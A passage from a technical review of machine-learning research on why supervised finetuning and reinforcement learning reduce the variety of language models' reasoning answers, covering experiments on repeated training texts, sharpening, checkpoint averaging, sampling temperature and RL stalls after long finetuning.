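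RL does well in the theorem because it starts with no preference among the correct answers and maximises the exact average reward, which gives them all equal credit. It ends up giving each a probability of about 1/K. Real RL learns from samples and starts from a model that already has preferences, so the selection bias that Gai and colleagues analysed favours the common solutions. The theorem leaves out this bias, which is one of the main reasons why RL makes language models' answers less varied.

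### Results that still favour RL

Lin and colleagues reproduced Chu and colleagues' basic observation, and long SFT on bare answers under one unchanging rule makes a model keep applying that rule even when it changes. RL seems to depend less on how the data is designed. After a short round of SFT on traces, Qwen trained with RL succeeded at Sokoban with renamed moves between 55% and 76% of the time, depending on the names. SFT on traces with one prompt ranged from 22% to 80%.

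RL may also damage a model's existing abilities less than SFT does. Lin and colleagues' review of earlier work describes experiments by Huan and colleagues in which RL on mathematics improved performance on other kinds of task, while SFT often worsened performance on tasks that need no reasoning. The models trained with RL also stayed closer to the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly found more forgetting after SFT. Some of the apparent disagreement arises because studies test different abilities, and a model can get better at science questions while getting worse at following instructions. Ren and colleagues started from base models, which had less instruction training to forget.

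Another argument for RL concerns self-correction. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's behaviour into writing a solution and deciding whether to keep or revise it. The paper cites an experiment in which finetuned models turned wrong answers into right ones only 3% to 5% of the time, regardless of how many corrections the SFT data contained. In the paper's own arithmetic experiments, RL improved the decisions about whether to revise more than it improved the solutions.

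Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They compare SFT to a penalty summed over tokens. A solution may take hundreds of tokens and the decision only one, so the solution accounts for most of the penalty, while the RL reward applies equally to both. But an RL update is also summed over tokens, then multiplied by a score for the whole trace, so the solution contributes most of the terms in both methods. A simpler difference is that RL can lower the probability of stopping at a wrong answer, whereas ordinary SFT only imitates the decisions in its traces.

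A model can still correct itself after SFT. Ren and colleagues give a geometry solution in which their 14-billion-parameter model, after eight epochs of SFT, finds an arithmetic error, goes back to the faulty step and reaches the right answer. We can't tell from one example how often this happens.

Yu and colleagues conclude that poor generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit of SFT. This is a fair reading of the evidence, but favourable conditions can be hard to arrange. They may require varied prompts, good traces, long training, a capable base model and sometimes a teacher trained with RL.

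### A model can generalise and still narrow

Like Chu and colleagues' original test, the experiments on prompts, training length and matched data measured accuracy, not the variety of repeated answers. A Sokoban model trained on varied prompts could learn to express its moves in any vocabulary and still always pick the same one of two equally good moves. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's Think model became far more accurate on GSM8K while its responses became more alike.

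Hou and colleagues come closest to measuring variety, but they count the methods a model uses across a whole test. A model could use 100 methods across 1,000 questions and still use the same method each time it answers a given question. It is still unknown whether their larger training sets preserve pass@k.

These findings count most against memorisation in the sense of learning rules that don't transfer. SFT doesn't always produce such rules, so they can't be a general explanation for narrowing. The findings are weaker evidence against memorisation in the sense of copying or closely fitting the training tokens, because a model can fit its traces very closely and still do well on new problems, as Kopiczko and colleagues found.

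Generalisation may even help to spread narrowing from training problems to test problems. The Countdown traces and the harmful requests show that a model can apply learned habits of reasoning to prompts very unlike its training data. If a model learns one template in training and applies it everywhere, its answers become less varied because it has generalised.

Researchers could test whether the loss of variety depends on a failure to generalise by using the intermediate checkpoints that Ren and colleagues have released. They could draw many samples per problem from each checkpoint and measure how varied the correct ones are. If variety kept falling while accuracy in programming and science recovered, the loss could not depend on that failure. If both recovered together, the link between memorisation and lost variety would look much stronger.

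## Separating repeated texts from sharpening

If memorising texts causes the loss of variety, training repeatedly on a few texts should lower pass@k more than the same number of updates on new texts. Kopiczko and colleagues made nearly this comparison and found that repetition raised pass@k.

### A fixed number of updates

They finetuned three base models, Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on long traces for mathematics, code, instructions and general conversation. Each update used one example, so a budget of 51,200 updates could cover 51,200 examples once, 1,600 examples 32 times or 400 examples 128 times. They chose the learning rate that worked best for the single pass, so the comparison did not favour repetition.

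The tests were AIME 2024 and 2025, with 16 responses per problem, and the science questions of GPQA, with four per question. The table gives single-try accuracy and pass@n, the share of problems with at least one correct response among the 16 or four. Both are percentages averaged over the three tests.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B, accuracy | Olmo3-7B, pass@n | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, pass@n | Qwen3-4B, accuracy | Qwen3-4B, pass@n |
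|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 40.1 | 15.0 | 35.2 | 8.4 | 28.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 63.8 | 33.4 | 62.8 | 29.1 | 50.3 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 68.5 | 37.6 | 70.9 | 25.7 | 50.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 73.7 | 36.2 | 61.6 | 22.9 | 49.7 |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 | 69.0 | 34.4 | 62.1 | 18.7 | 40.3 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 71.5 | 30.4 | 61.4 | 12.4 | 37.6 |

Olmo's pass@n rose from 40.1% after one epoch to 73.7% after 32, even though the model was overfitting by the usual standards. By then its token accuracy on the training traces had reached 100%. On held-out traces, its loss rose and the entropy of its predictions fell.

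The fall in entropy is weak evidence of how much the model's own attempts differ. The entropy was measured on held-out traces, so it reflects the model's uncertainty about the next token when the preceding text comes from the teacher's solution rather than from the model itself.

### Responses that never finish

Much of the gain came from Olmo finishing more of its responses, since an unfinished response counts as wrong. After one epoch, Olmo finished only 24% of its responses within the 30,000-token limit, and after 32 epochs it finished about 89%. Kopiczko and colleagues break down Olmo's 792 responses to GPQA questions.

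| Epochs | Finished | Correct, of all responses | Correct, of finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Overall accuracy tripled, but accuracy among finished responses hardly changed. Most of the improvement on this test therefore plausibly comes from the model learning to finish its responses. It may also have become somewhat better at reasoning, because the responses that finished after one epoch were probably for easier questions.

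Finishing more often also raises pass@k, so pass@k can rise even when a model's answers become much less varied. Suppose every question is equally hard and 43% of finished responses are correct. If a model finishes 31% of its responses, each try succeeds with probability 0.13 and pass@4 is 0.44. If it finishes 99%, each try succeeds with probability 0.43 and pass@4 is 0.89.

### What happens after 16 epochs

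Comparing runs from 16 epochs onwards is a fairer test of memorisation, because by then Olmo was finishing almost every GPQA response. Training for 128 epochs instead of 16 meant repeating each example eight times as often, on a training set one eighth the size. Across this range, Olmo's accuracy stayed between 38% and 39%, and its pass@n moved between 68.5% and 73.7% with no clear trend, so the extra repetition did no visible harm to coverage.

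The Qwen models did get worse with more epochs. When Qwen3-8B went from 16 to 32 epochs, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points while pass@n fell by 9.3. That looks like narrowing, and token accuracy rose from 97.7% to 100% over the same period. But from 32 to 128 epochs, accuracy fell by another 5.8 points while pass@n barely fell, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in narrowing. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell by more than half between 8 and 128 epochs, and pass@n fell by a quarter. This looks more like a general decline in quality than a trade of variety for accuracy.

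Each setting had only one training run. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem moves the average pass@n by about a point. A few unlucky problems can't easily explain the 9.3-point drop, but one such drop among three models is weak evidence that repetition makes answers less varied. Kopiczko and colleagues also compare finetuned models only with one another, so their table can't show whether all the finetuned models gave less varied answers than their base models.

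### Eliciting skills the model already has

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the base model already has, and that the model becomes confident in its own ways of reasoning, which differ from those in the held-out traces. This is close to the sharpening explanation, but they do not claim to have found the cause of the repetition advantage.

Two of their other experiments support that reading. In one, after 16 epochs on 400 traces, Olmo scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA when the traces had wrong final answers, against 37.3% and 23.4% when they had correct ones. In the other, the teacher was Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a tenth of Olmo's size. With 6,400 updates, training on 200 of its traces repeated 32 times gave a pass@n of 54.0%, while training on 6,400 of its traces seen once gave 13.7%. Since Olmo gains this much from wrong answers or a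 tiny teacher, it is probably not learning much new mathematics from them.

The teacher still mattered when the budget grew to 25,600 updates. The best pass@n fell to 49.5% with the small teacher's traces but rose from 55.0% to 66.6% with traces from Qwen3-8B. If training only brought out existing skills, trace quality should matter less than this. Learning when to stop could also explain both experiments, since a wrong solution shows how a response ends just as well as a correct one does.

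### Other comparisons of repeated and new data

Ren and colleagues found the same advantage with Qwen3-14B-Base. Training on 2,500 examples eight times clearly beat training on 20,000 examples once, with 640 updates of 32 examples each in both cases. Training on all 20,000 examples eight times did better still, but used batches eight times as large. Many responses ran out of tokens during the early dip in their main experiment, which suggests that finishing responses within the token limit matters here too.

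Repetition doesn't help with every kind of trace. *Zipping the Thought* (2026) studies compressed traces, which make responses shorter. Training for 64 epochs instead of one on the same 6,000 examples improved results for "composed" traces but worsened them for "implicit" ones. The paper suggests that implicit traces are more prone to memorisation or to overfitting to a particular length.

*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that many epochs reduce variety. It compares two checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B, after 3 and 10 epochs of finetuning on synthetic mathematics problems. Their accuracy on GSM8K was about the same, at 75.6% and 76.4%, but the later checkpoint assigned much less probability to the reference solutions. Its perplexity on them, the exponential of the average loss per token, was more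 than four times as high.

Ruan and colleagues report that the later checkpoint's responses were less varied and that its average accuracy on out-of-distribution mathematics tests was 58.1%, compared with 60.2% for the earlier checkpoint. It was also more easily disturbed by harmless added openings such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together". With these, its average accuracy on GSM8K fell to 72.4%, compared with 74.1% for the earlier checkpoint.

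However, the later checkpoint had received more than three times as many updates, as well as more repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of updates fixed, but their repeated sets contained fewer problems as well as fewer texts. Neither comparison separates the effect of repeating texts from the effects of longer training, fewer problems or sharpening.

### Four versions of one model

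*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) separated these causes by training four versions of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. All the training texts were the base model's own correct solutions to competition problems, so they taught it little that was new. Each version was trained for 140 updates of 32 examples at the same learning rate.

| Version | Problems | Solutions used for training | Times each text appeared |
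|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 579 | One per problem | 7.7 on average |
| Once-trained | 4,480 | One per problem | 1 |
| Fresh-solution | 579 | A different one at each visit | About 1 |
| Sharpened | 4,480 | One per problem, sampled at temperature 0.5 | About 1 |

Training used the same problems for the fresh-solution model and the drilled model, in the same order and equally often. The two differ only in how much their training texts were repeated. The sharpened model's training texts had almost no repetition, but they favoured tokens that the base model already considered likely. Sampling at a low temperature is similar to using the power distributions in the theory of sharpening, but it works token by token.

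Sheikh tested the models on 221 of the harder problems in MATH-500, with four responses per problem. Every response started inside the model's reasoning block, so that a model could not score badly just by skipping its reasoning. At the end of this training, the four versions scored between 93.1% and 95.4%, and the base model scored 94.7%, so repetition had no visible effect on accuracy.

### A measure of what repetition changed

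To look for a hidden difference, Sheikh took solutions written by the base model and measured how much less probable each trained model found them:

B = average over tokens of [log π_base(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

Here π is the trained model, and B estimates its per-token KL divergence from the base model. B is zero if training did not change the base model's distribution, and it grows as the trained model gives less probability to text the base model would write.

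B was 0.111 nats for the drilled model, so it gave the base model's tokens about 10% lower probability on average. B was 0.0004 nats for both the once-trained model and the fresh-solution model. The large change in the distribution therefore came from repeating texts, and training on few problems had almost no effect.

About 63% of the drilled model's B came from positions where it still ranked the base model's top token first but was surer of it. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and training moves them to 0.95 and 0.05. The favourite is the same, and the expected contribution to B at that position is

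0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.95) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.05) = 0.14 nats

Most of the effect of repetition here thus takes the form that sharpening predicts. The drilled model kept only 0.48 of the probability that the base model gave to alternative tokens. This is a large loss, and the closest Sheikh comes to measuring lost variety, but it counts every alternative token, including those that change only the wording.

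Repeating ordinary samples can sharpen a model because every repetition pushes it towards the same continuations. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the base model takes one continuation 60% of the time and another 40%. Eight fresh solutions would include the less common continuation about three times, so the updates would largely cancel. Eight passes over a single solution would all push towards whichever continuation it contains. In the repeated texts, 85.1% of tokens were already the base model's top choice, so the updates usually made that choice more likely.

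The drilled model had not memorised its texts to near-perfect token accuracy. Its top prediction matched 90.7% of their tokens, compared with 85.1% for the base model. Kopiczko and colleagues' Olmo model reached 92.2% after eight epochs and kept improving, so Sheikh's result comes from a model that fitted its texts less closely than the models in their most heavily repeated runs.

### Accuracy after later training

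The versions began to differ when Sheikh trained them further on other data. One later stage was ordinary instruction tuning, a single pass over 8,544 human-written examples at the original learning rate. The other two were stress tests of 20 updates at three times that rate, one on the same kind of instructions and one on short program puzzles with only the answers as targets.

| Version | B (nats per token) | Before later training | One epoch of instructions | Stress test, instructions | Stress test, bare answers |
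|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Drilled | 0.111 | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 0.0004 | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 0.0004 | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharpened | 0.082 | 93.1% | – | 95.0% | 92.4% |

The drilled model was damaged, but the fresh-solution model, which was trained on equally few problems, was not, so the damage comes from training repeatedly on the same texts. Sheikh had decided in advance that this conclusion would require a gap of at least 20 points between the two models, and the gaps were 36.4 and 72.5 points.

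Two further runs with new problems and new starting values showed an effect in the same direction, but its size varied widely. The drilled model's extra loss under the instruction stress test ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points, counting a second set of drilled problems from the first run. The break also appeared in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and on an arithmetic puzzle.

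Reasoning traces usually come from a teacher model, so Sheikh repeated the experiment with traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The model trained repeatedly on the same traces fell from 95.0% to 33.7% under one stress test and to 1.1% under the other, while models that saw each trace about once stayed near 95%. At the gentler learning rate, the repeatedly trained model's extra drop was only 6.9 points. Training also barely moved the student towards its teacher, lowering its loss on held-out traces by only about 1%. The experiment therefore tests the effect of repeating teacher texts more than the effect of full training on a teacher.

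### More than sharpening

The sharpened model is the most useful comparison for telling the explanations apart. Its B was about three-quarters of the drilled model's, but its losses under both stress tests were within two points of the once-trained model's. Sheikh concludes that repeated texts have an effect beyond the sharpening they cause.

Sheikh points out two gaps in that conclusion. Nobody checked whether the sharpened model had become more confident in the same places as the drilled one. Models might also break only when B passes a threshold somewhere between 0.082 and 0.111. The results for this model are consistent with a threshold, since a drilled model saved after 3.3 passes had a B of just 0.016 and lost almost nothing.

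Results from other models make a single threshold for all of them unlikely. The sharpened 9B model's B was about 18% of the base model's own loss per token. Nemotron drilled for 3.3 passes had a B of only 0.8% on that scale, yet it lost 25.8 points under the instruction stress test, about twice as many as its once-trained counterpart. On the arithmetic puzzle, a model trained on its starting model's samples alongside the drilled ones had a B of 0.0085 and still lost 27.1 points. B is therefore a poor guide to how fragile a model is, but the 9B model could still have a threshold of its own.

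It is still unclear what else makes the drilled model fragile. After two updates of the instruction stress test, the log-probability it assigned to its own earlier solutions had fallen by 0.067 nats per token, compared with 0.0005 for the once-trained model. Sheikh suggests, but has not tested, that drilling concentrates probability on a few routes to a solution and removes it from the alternatives. Later training would then disturb those routes, and the alternatives would not return to replace them. If so, lost variety would be part of the cause of fragility. The sharpened model is evidence against the simplest form of this idea, because it had presumably lost alternatives too.

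### How quickly the reasoning came back

The broken models failed mainly by ending their responses too soon. After the bare-answer stress test, the drilled model's median response was 103 tokens long, compared with 1,294 for the once-trained model. Adding "Wait" whenever a response ended too soon recovered 41% of the extra loss after the instruction stress test and 6.5% after the bare-answer test.

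Sheikh got far better results by briefly training the broken models further on the base model's correct solutions to new problems. After the instruction stress test, one update raised the drilled model's score from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates, or 160 examples, raised it to 93.9%. Even the model that had fallen to 1.1% recovered to 91.5% after five updates.

To check whether these updates had simply retaught the model mathematics, Sheikh tried 20 updates on the base model's reasoned replies to chat prompts, which contain almost no mathematics. Accuracy rose to 94.0% after the instruction stress test and 92.3% after the bare-answer one. The later training had suppressed the reasoning without erasing it. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether the drilled model's alternatives also came back.

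The damage was also easy to prevent. In a gentler later stage of 60 updates on instructions at the original learning rate, the drilled model lost 13.1 points more than the once-trained model. The difference shrank to 1.1 points when two of the 32 examples in every batch came from the model's earlier training texts. Developers who keep some reasoning data in later training may therefore never see the damage, but someone who adapts a released model without that data could.

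### Multiplication in base 7

The base model could already solve almost every problem in the main experiments, so Sheikh built another task to see what repetition does when the model has something to learn. The task was to multiply two five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens, which the base model managed 0.2% of the time. A program generated the training solutions using several methods.

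| Version | Before later training | After the gentler stage | After the instruction stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 37.9% | 26.6% | 0.1% |
| Once-trained | 66.3% | 50.8% | 0.4% |
| Fresh-solution | 58.1% | 38.7% | 0.4% |

In this experiment, repetition mainly reduced how much the model learned. With the same problems and the same number of updates, training on a different solution each time a problem appeared gave a score 20 points higher than repeating the same solution. All three versions later proved fragile, and the model trained on repeated solutions lost no more points in the gentler stage than the others.

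This result conflicts with Kopiczko and colleagues' finding that repetition beats new data. Both results could hold if repetition helps a model use a skill it already has, or teaches it to finish long responses, but is bad at teaching a new procedure. The multiplication solutions averaged only 871 tokens, so finishing was less of an obstacle. However, this was a single artificial task, and the base model could do most of the multiplications when it had four times as many tokens.

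### The experiment that is still missing

Sheikh's design separates repetition from sharpening, but it measures how much accuracy a model retains after later training, not how much its answers to the same problem vary. Kopiczko and colleagues measured pass@k but did not separate these causes. A study could combine the two approaches by drawing many samples per problem from Sheikh's four versions before any later training, then measuring pass@k and the number of different methods among equal numbers of correct responses.

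The test problems would have to be harder. With single-try accuracy near 95%, pass@k has almost no room to rise or fall. The sharpened model should also match the drilled one in B, which a sampling temperature below 0.5 could probably achieve. That would deal with the possible threshold as well. The possible results would mean different things:

- If the drilled and sharpened models lost equal amounts of variety, sharpening would be enough to explain the loss, and repetition would be one way of producing it.
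- If the drilled model lost clearly more, repeated texts would have an effect of their own on variety, as they seem to on fragility.
- If the fresh-solution model also lost variety, having few problems would be part of the cause.

The training problems could provide a clearer test. Some of the solutions repeated in training must have used a method that the base model rarely chooses. On those problems, sharpening should make that method rarer and memorisation should make it more common, so counting methods would tell the two apart. The comparison should also include both full finetuning and traces from a teacher model. Sheikh trained only adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that leave the base model's weights unchanged. Training adapters tends to teach the model less and make it forget less than full finetuning does, and it may also make lost behaviour easier to restore.

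In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, training on a model's own independently written solutions barely changed pass@k at large k, which suggests that the once-trained model would keep most of its variety. Ju and colleagues compared one and three solutions per problem, training on every text for 12 epochs. Selecting varied problems and solutions still raised pass@16 by an average of 2.8 points across three benchmarks, so varied data can help even when each text is repeated equally often. They also compared training on 3,600 examples once with training on 300 examples 12 times, but the 300 were again selected for variety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

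A first test may not need any new training. Sheikh sampled four responses from the drilled, once-trained and fresh-solution models on each of 59 recent AIME problems, where all three scored between 69% and 72% before later training. Comparing their pass@4 would show whether the drilled model had already lost coverage despite its similar accuracy, though with so few problems and samples, only a large difference would be detectable.

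## Whether the lost variety can be recovered

A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so SFT never removes a response completely. The effort needed to bring back a rare response matters more in practice. If a different sampling method or a few training updates are enough, SFT has only made the response unlikely, but if it takes a large amount of new data, the model may have lost the ability to produce it.

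If sharpening or ambiguous choices explain the loss, variety should be easy to recover, because probability has only moved between responses that the model can already write. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute part of the loss to forgetting, so they would expect some of it to last. Memorisation is compatible with either result, because a model could memorise its training texts with or without forgetting what it learned earlier.

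Recovery also depends on where in the answer the probability was lost. Suppose SFT reduces a method's probability to about one in a trillion. If nearly all of the drop comes at the first step, forcing the model to take that step brings the method back. If the drop is instead spread over 40 steps, each with a probability of one half, forcing any one of them only raises the method's probability to about two in a trillion.

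### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

Dang and colleagues recovered pass@k by combining two checkpoints from the same SFT run. Each parameter of the new model is the average of its values in the two checkpoints:

w = ½ w_early + ½ w_late

WiSE-FT was introduced earlier by Wortsman and colleagues, who averaged the weights of a finetuned model with those of the model before finetuning. Dang and colleagues used a checkpoint from after the first epoch of SFT instead of the base model. Averaging produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than either checkpoint.

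In the main experiments, where pass@k had fallen with longer SFT, averaging each later checkpoint with the early one kept both pass@1 and pass@k rising. Over a range of unequal proportions, the averaged model also had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. On MATH, it beat the last checkpoint by 5% to 7% when a majority vote or a separate scoring model chose among the samples.

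Averaging an early and a late checkpoint also helped in the OpenThoughts run, where the growth of pass@k had slowed but pass@k had never fallen. The early checkpoint in that run came from the third of five epochs. Later RL on GSM8K and MATH reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from an averaged model than from either an early or a late checkpoint.

These results show that developers can get the variety back, but not that the late checkpoint still had it. Suppose an early checkpoint solves each of two problems 40% of the time, while a late checkpoint always solves the first and never solves the second. The late checkpoint's pass@8 is 0.5. Taking four of the eight samples from each checkpoint raises pass@8 to 0.94, although the late checkpoint itself has not become more varied.

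Averaging parameters does more than this kind of alternation, which lowers pass@1 from 0.5 to 0.45 in the example. But some or all of the recovered variety could still come from the early checkpoint.

### Why a higher temperature recovers less

Dang and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which uses only the late checkpoint, increased pass@k, but not to the level of the final averaged model at any point in training. For the last Gemma checkpoint on GSM8K, a temperature of 1.5 made success rates on individual problems less extreme but also raised the average error rate. Averaging the checkpoints lowered both the average error rate and its variance across problems.

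*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) explains why raising the temperature can fail to recover variety. At most positions in a text only a few tokens are acceptable, but the model gives a little probability to all the others. A higher temperature raises the probability of the acceptable alternatives, but it raises the probability of the unacceptable tokens even more.

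Suppose the model's favourite token has a probability of 0.9, one good alternative has 0.099, and 50,000 unacceptable tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally.

| Temperature | Favourite | Good alternative | All unacceptable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 1.3 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1.6 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

As the sampling temperature rises, the good alternative becomes more likely at first and then less likely. Verine and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, coverage of the acceptable texts also rises and then falls, eventually dropping below its level at a temperature of 1. They recommend training for coverage first and lowering the temperature later if the user wants more reliable output.

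Sampling programs can discard very unlikely tokens, but a higher temperature still makes mistakes more likely at steps with only one right continuation, such as the result of a sum. Dang and colleagues tried min-p, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. At Qwen's last checkpoint, it raised pass@8 only from 0.737 to 0.744.

Although adjusting the temperature has limits, the correct answer was still among that checkpoint's eight most probable answers on 87.8% of problems. The best figure for any checkpoint was 90.1%, so longer training pushed a few correct answers out of the top eight. This drop of 2.3 points is as large as the drop in ordinary pass@8, but a sampler that tried each of the eight answers once would raise pass@8 by far more than longer training lowered it.

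### Starting from other first tokens

Nguyen and colleagues picked the first token of each response uniformly at random from the model's eight most likely tokens, then let the model continue normally. They tested this on GSM8K with Qwen-2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, after SFT on reworded mathematics problems.

With ordinary sampling, pass@k fell late in training while pass@1 kept rising, but varying the first token made late pass@k substantially higher. This is more direct evidence than weight averaging, because all the responses came from the late checkpoint. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that SFT had suppressed the model's other ways of solving problems without erasing them.

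They also compared the method with higher temperatures, to check that it did more than add randomness.

| Model | Epoch | Measure | Varied first token | Temperature 1.3 | Temperature 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 1 | Pass@8 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 1 | Pass@64 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 8 | Pass@8 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 8 | Pass@64 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
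| EvoLM-1B | 1 | Pass@8 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| EvoLM-1B | 1 | Pass@64 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| EvoLM-1B | 8 | Pass@8 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| EvoLM-1B | 8 | Pass@64 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Varied first tokens did much better than high temperatures after one epoch, when the model had narrowed least and high temperatures mostly produced errors. By the eighth epoch, when there was more variety to recover, their lead over a temperature of 1.3 was only 0.01 or 0.02 at pass@8. At pass@64, they still led by 0.01 for Qwen, but the higher temperature did slightly better for EvoLM. Their advantage at pass@1 was also small by then, with 0.42 against 0.41 for Qwen.

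The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that variety is lost specifically at the first token. It is better evidence that alternatives survive in the late checkpoint, since two different sampling methods both found them. Zhou and Li's result in the Countdown puzzle, where a trained model could often finish solutions whose openings it seldom chose, suggests that alternatives also survive RL.

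Karouzos and colleagues conclude instead that changes at sampling time alone can't solve the problem, but the two findings are compatible. They base their conclusion largely on a test with Olmo 3's reasoning switched off, which changes the format of a response but doesn't steer the model towards a different method. They also measured how far apart the answers were, and a model can gain pass@k from a few rare correct answers without the average distance changing much.

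### Ability lost in only one mode

Another experiment shows that SFT can change how a model reasons in one context and leave its abilities intact in another. The researchers finetuned several models on ordinary chat responses, half written by the model being finetuned and half by a different model. A label in the prompt marked each model's own responses as mode A and the other model's as mode B. The researchers then gave the finetuned models mathematics problems under each label.

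Accuracy fell in mode B but not in mode A. The same parameters still solved the problems under the mode A label, so the training had evidently not destroyed the ability to solve them. The researchers think that the other model's text pushed the finetuned model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning, which it used badly.

Updating all the parameters gave less consistent results than training small adapters. Two Qwen models still showed the separation, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got worse in both modes.

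This experiment measured ability rather than variety, and a model could keep its full accuracy in mode A while giving the same solution every time. The training texts were also chat responses, not reasoning traces. The experiment is useful here mainly because it shows that a large change in behaviour after SFT need not mean a large loss of knowledge.

### Recovery through more supervised training

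In that work, further SFT on a model's own earlier chat responses usually restored the lost accuracy. Sheikh similarly found that 160 examples brought back most of a broken model's accuracy. That is probably too few to have taught the model the mathematics again.

The evidence on variety itself comes from Olmo 3, whose developers finetuned the narrowed Think model on broader data to make Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues found that Instruct regained a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. This result shows that narrowing is partly reversible, but not whether Think still had the original ways of answering, because the finetuning used about 2.2 million examples, enough to teach new ways as well as revive old ones.

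### What RL does with equally good options

RL starts from whatever the model already samples, so it is doubtful that RL can restore variety. Dang and colleagues analyse the simplest case, a bandit, in which the model makes one choice from a fixed list. K of the options are good and earn a reward of 1, and one is bad and earns 0. The model keeps a score for each option and turns the scores into probabilities, as a language model does with logits.

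They first consider REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm. When the model picks a good option that has probability p, the update raises that option's score by η(1 − p), where η is the step size, and lowers every other score by η times that option's own probability. Averaged over the model's choices, the score of good option i changes by

η × pᵢ × p_bad

The more common good options therefore gain probability faster than the rare ones until the bad option is gone. After that, the probabilities don't change on average, but chance still moves them, as in the random drift of self-distillation. As one option approaches certainty, the model rarely picks anything else, and the updates shrink.

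Dang and colleagues prove that one good option ends up with all the probability under both REINFORCE and GRPO if training continues indefinitely, the steps are small enough and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. A real run might stop long before that happens. GRPO skips every group in which all the samples are correct, so its updates become rare as the bad option disappears.

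The second theorem adds a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting distribution. If REINFORCE then converges, the good options keep their starting ratios, so variety among them can't exceed its starting level. Suppose three good options begin with probabilities of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05, and a bad option has 0.20. If RL reduces the bad option's probability to almost zero, the good ones end up at about 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06.

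The ratios come from the penalty's reference model. In principle, using an earlier, more varied checkpoint as the reference would pull the ratios towards that checkpoint's, as long as training sampled the rare options often enough. As with weight averaging, the variety would come from outside the narrowed model.

Both theorems concern a single problem whose good options all earn the same reward. They don't rule out RL improving pass@k on a problem where the model's most likely answer is wrong, since RL can then shift probability from that answer to a rare correct one.

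Olmo 3's results also depart from the first theorem. Its Think model went through RL without a KL penalty, yet it regained some variety, though only about 5% of what it had lost. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that, without the penalty, the model could rediscover responses that earlier stages had suppressed. RL on about 105,000 prompts also lets an update on one problem affect many others, an effect that a bandit model omits.

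### How longer SFT can make RL stall

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested how the length of SFT affects later RL. They finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on a teacher's traces for 5,000 programming problems, saved checkpoints after 1 to 5.8 epochs, and trained each one for 400 GRPO updates without a KL penalty. The results are averages over three runs.

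| Epochs of SFT | Entropy (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@10 before RL | Pass@64 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.932 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.901 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.907 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.700 | 0.897 | 0.481 |

The checkpoint with the best pass@1 before RL performed worst during RL. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that learn to navigate software screens. Among models trained with SFT for one to five epochs, the one trained for a single epoch started RL with a lower reward but ended with the highest.

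Aphale and Liu explain the stall as a cycle:

1. Long SFT lowers the model's entropy.
2. The eight samples that GRPO draws for each problem become nearly alike, and few of them are correct. In one run that started from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, the success rate was 8.5% after 50 updates and 2.0% after 200.
3. Most groups then contain only failures, so they produce no update.
4. Without a useful signal the model can't improve, and leftover effects of the training algorithm wear down its abilities further.

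The third step has a simple formula. If each of g samples succeeds with probability p, the average variance of the rewards within a group is

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

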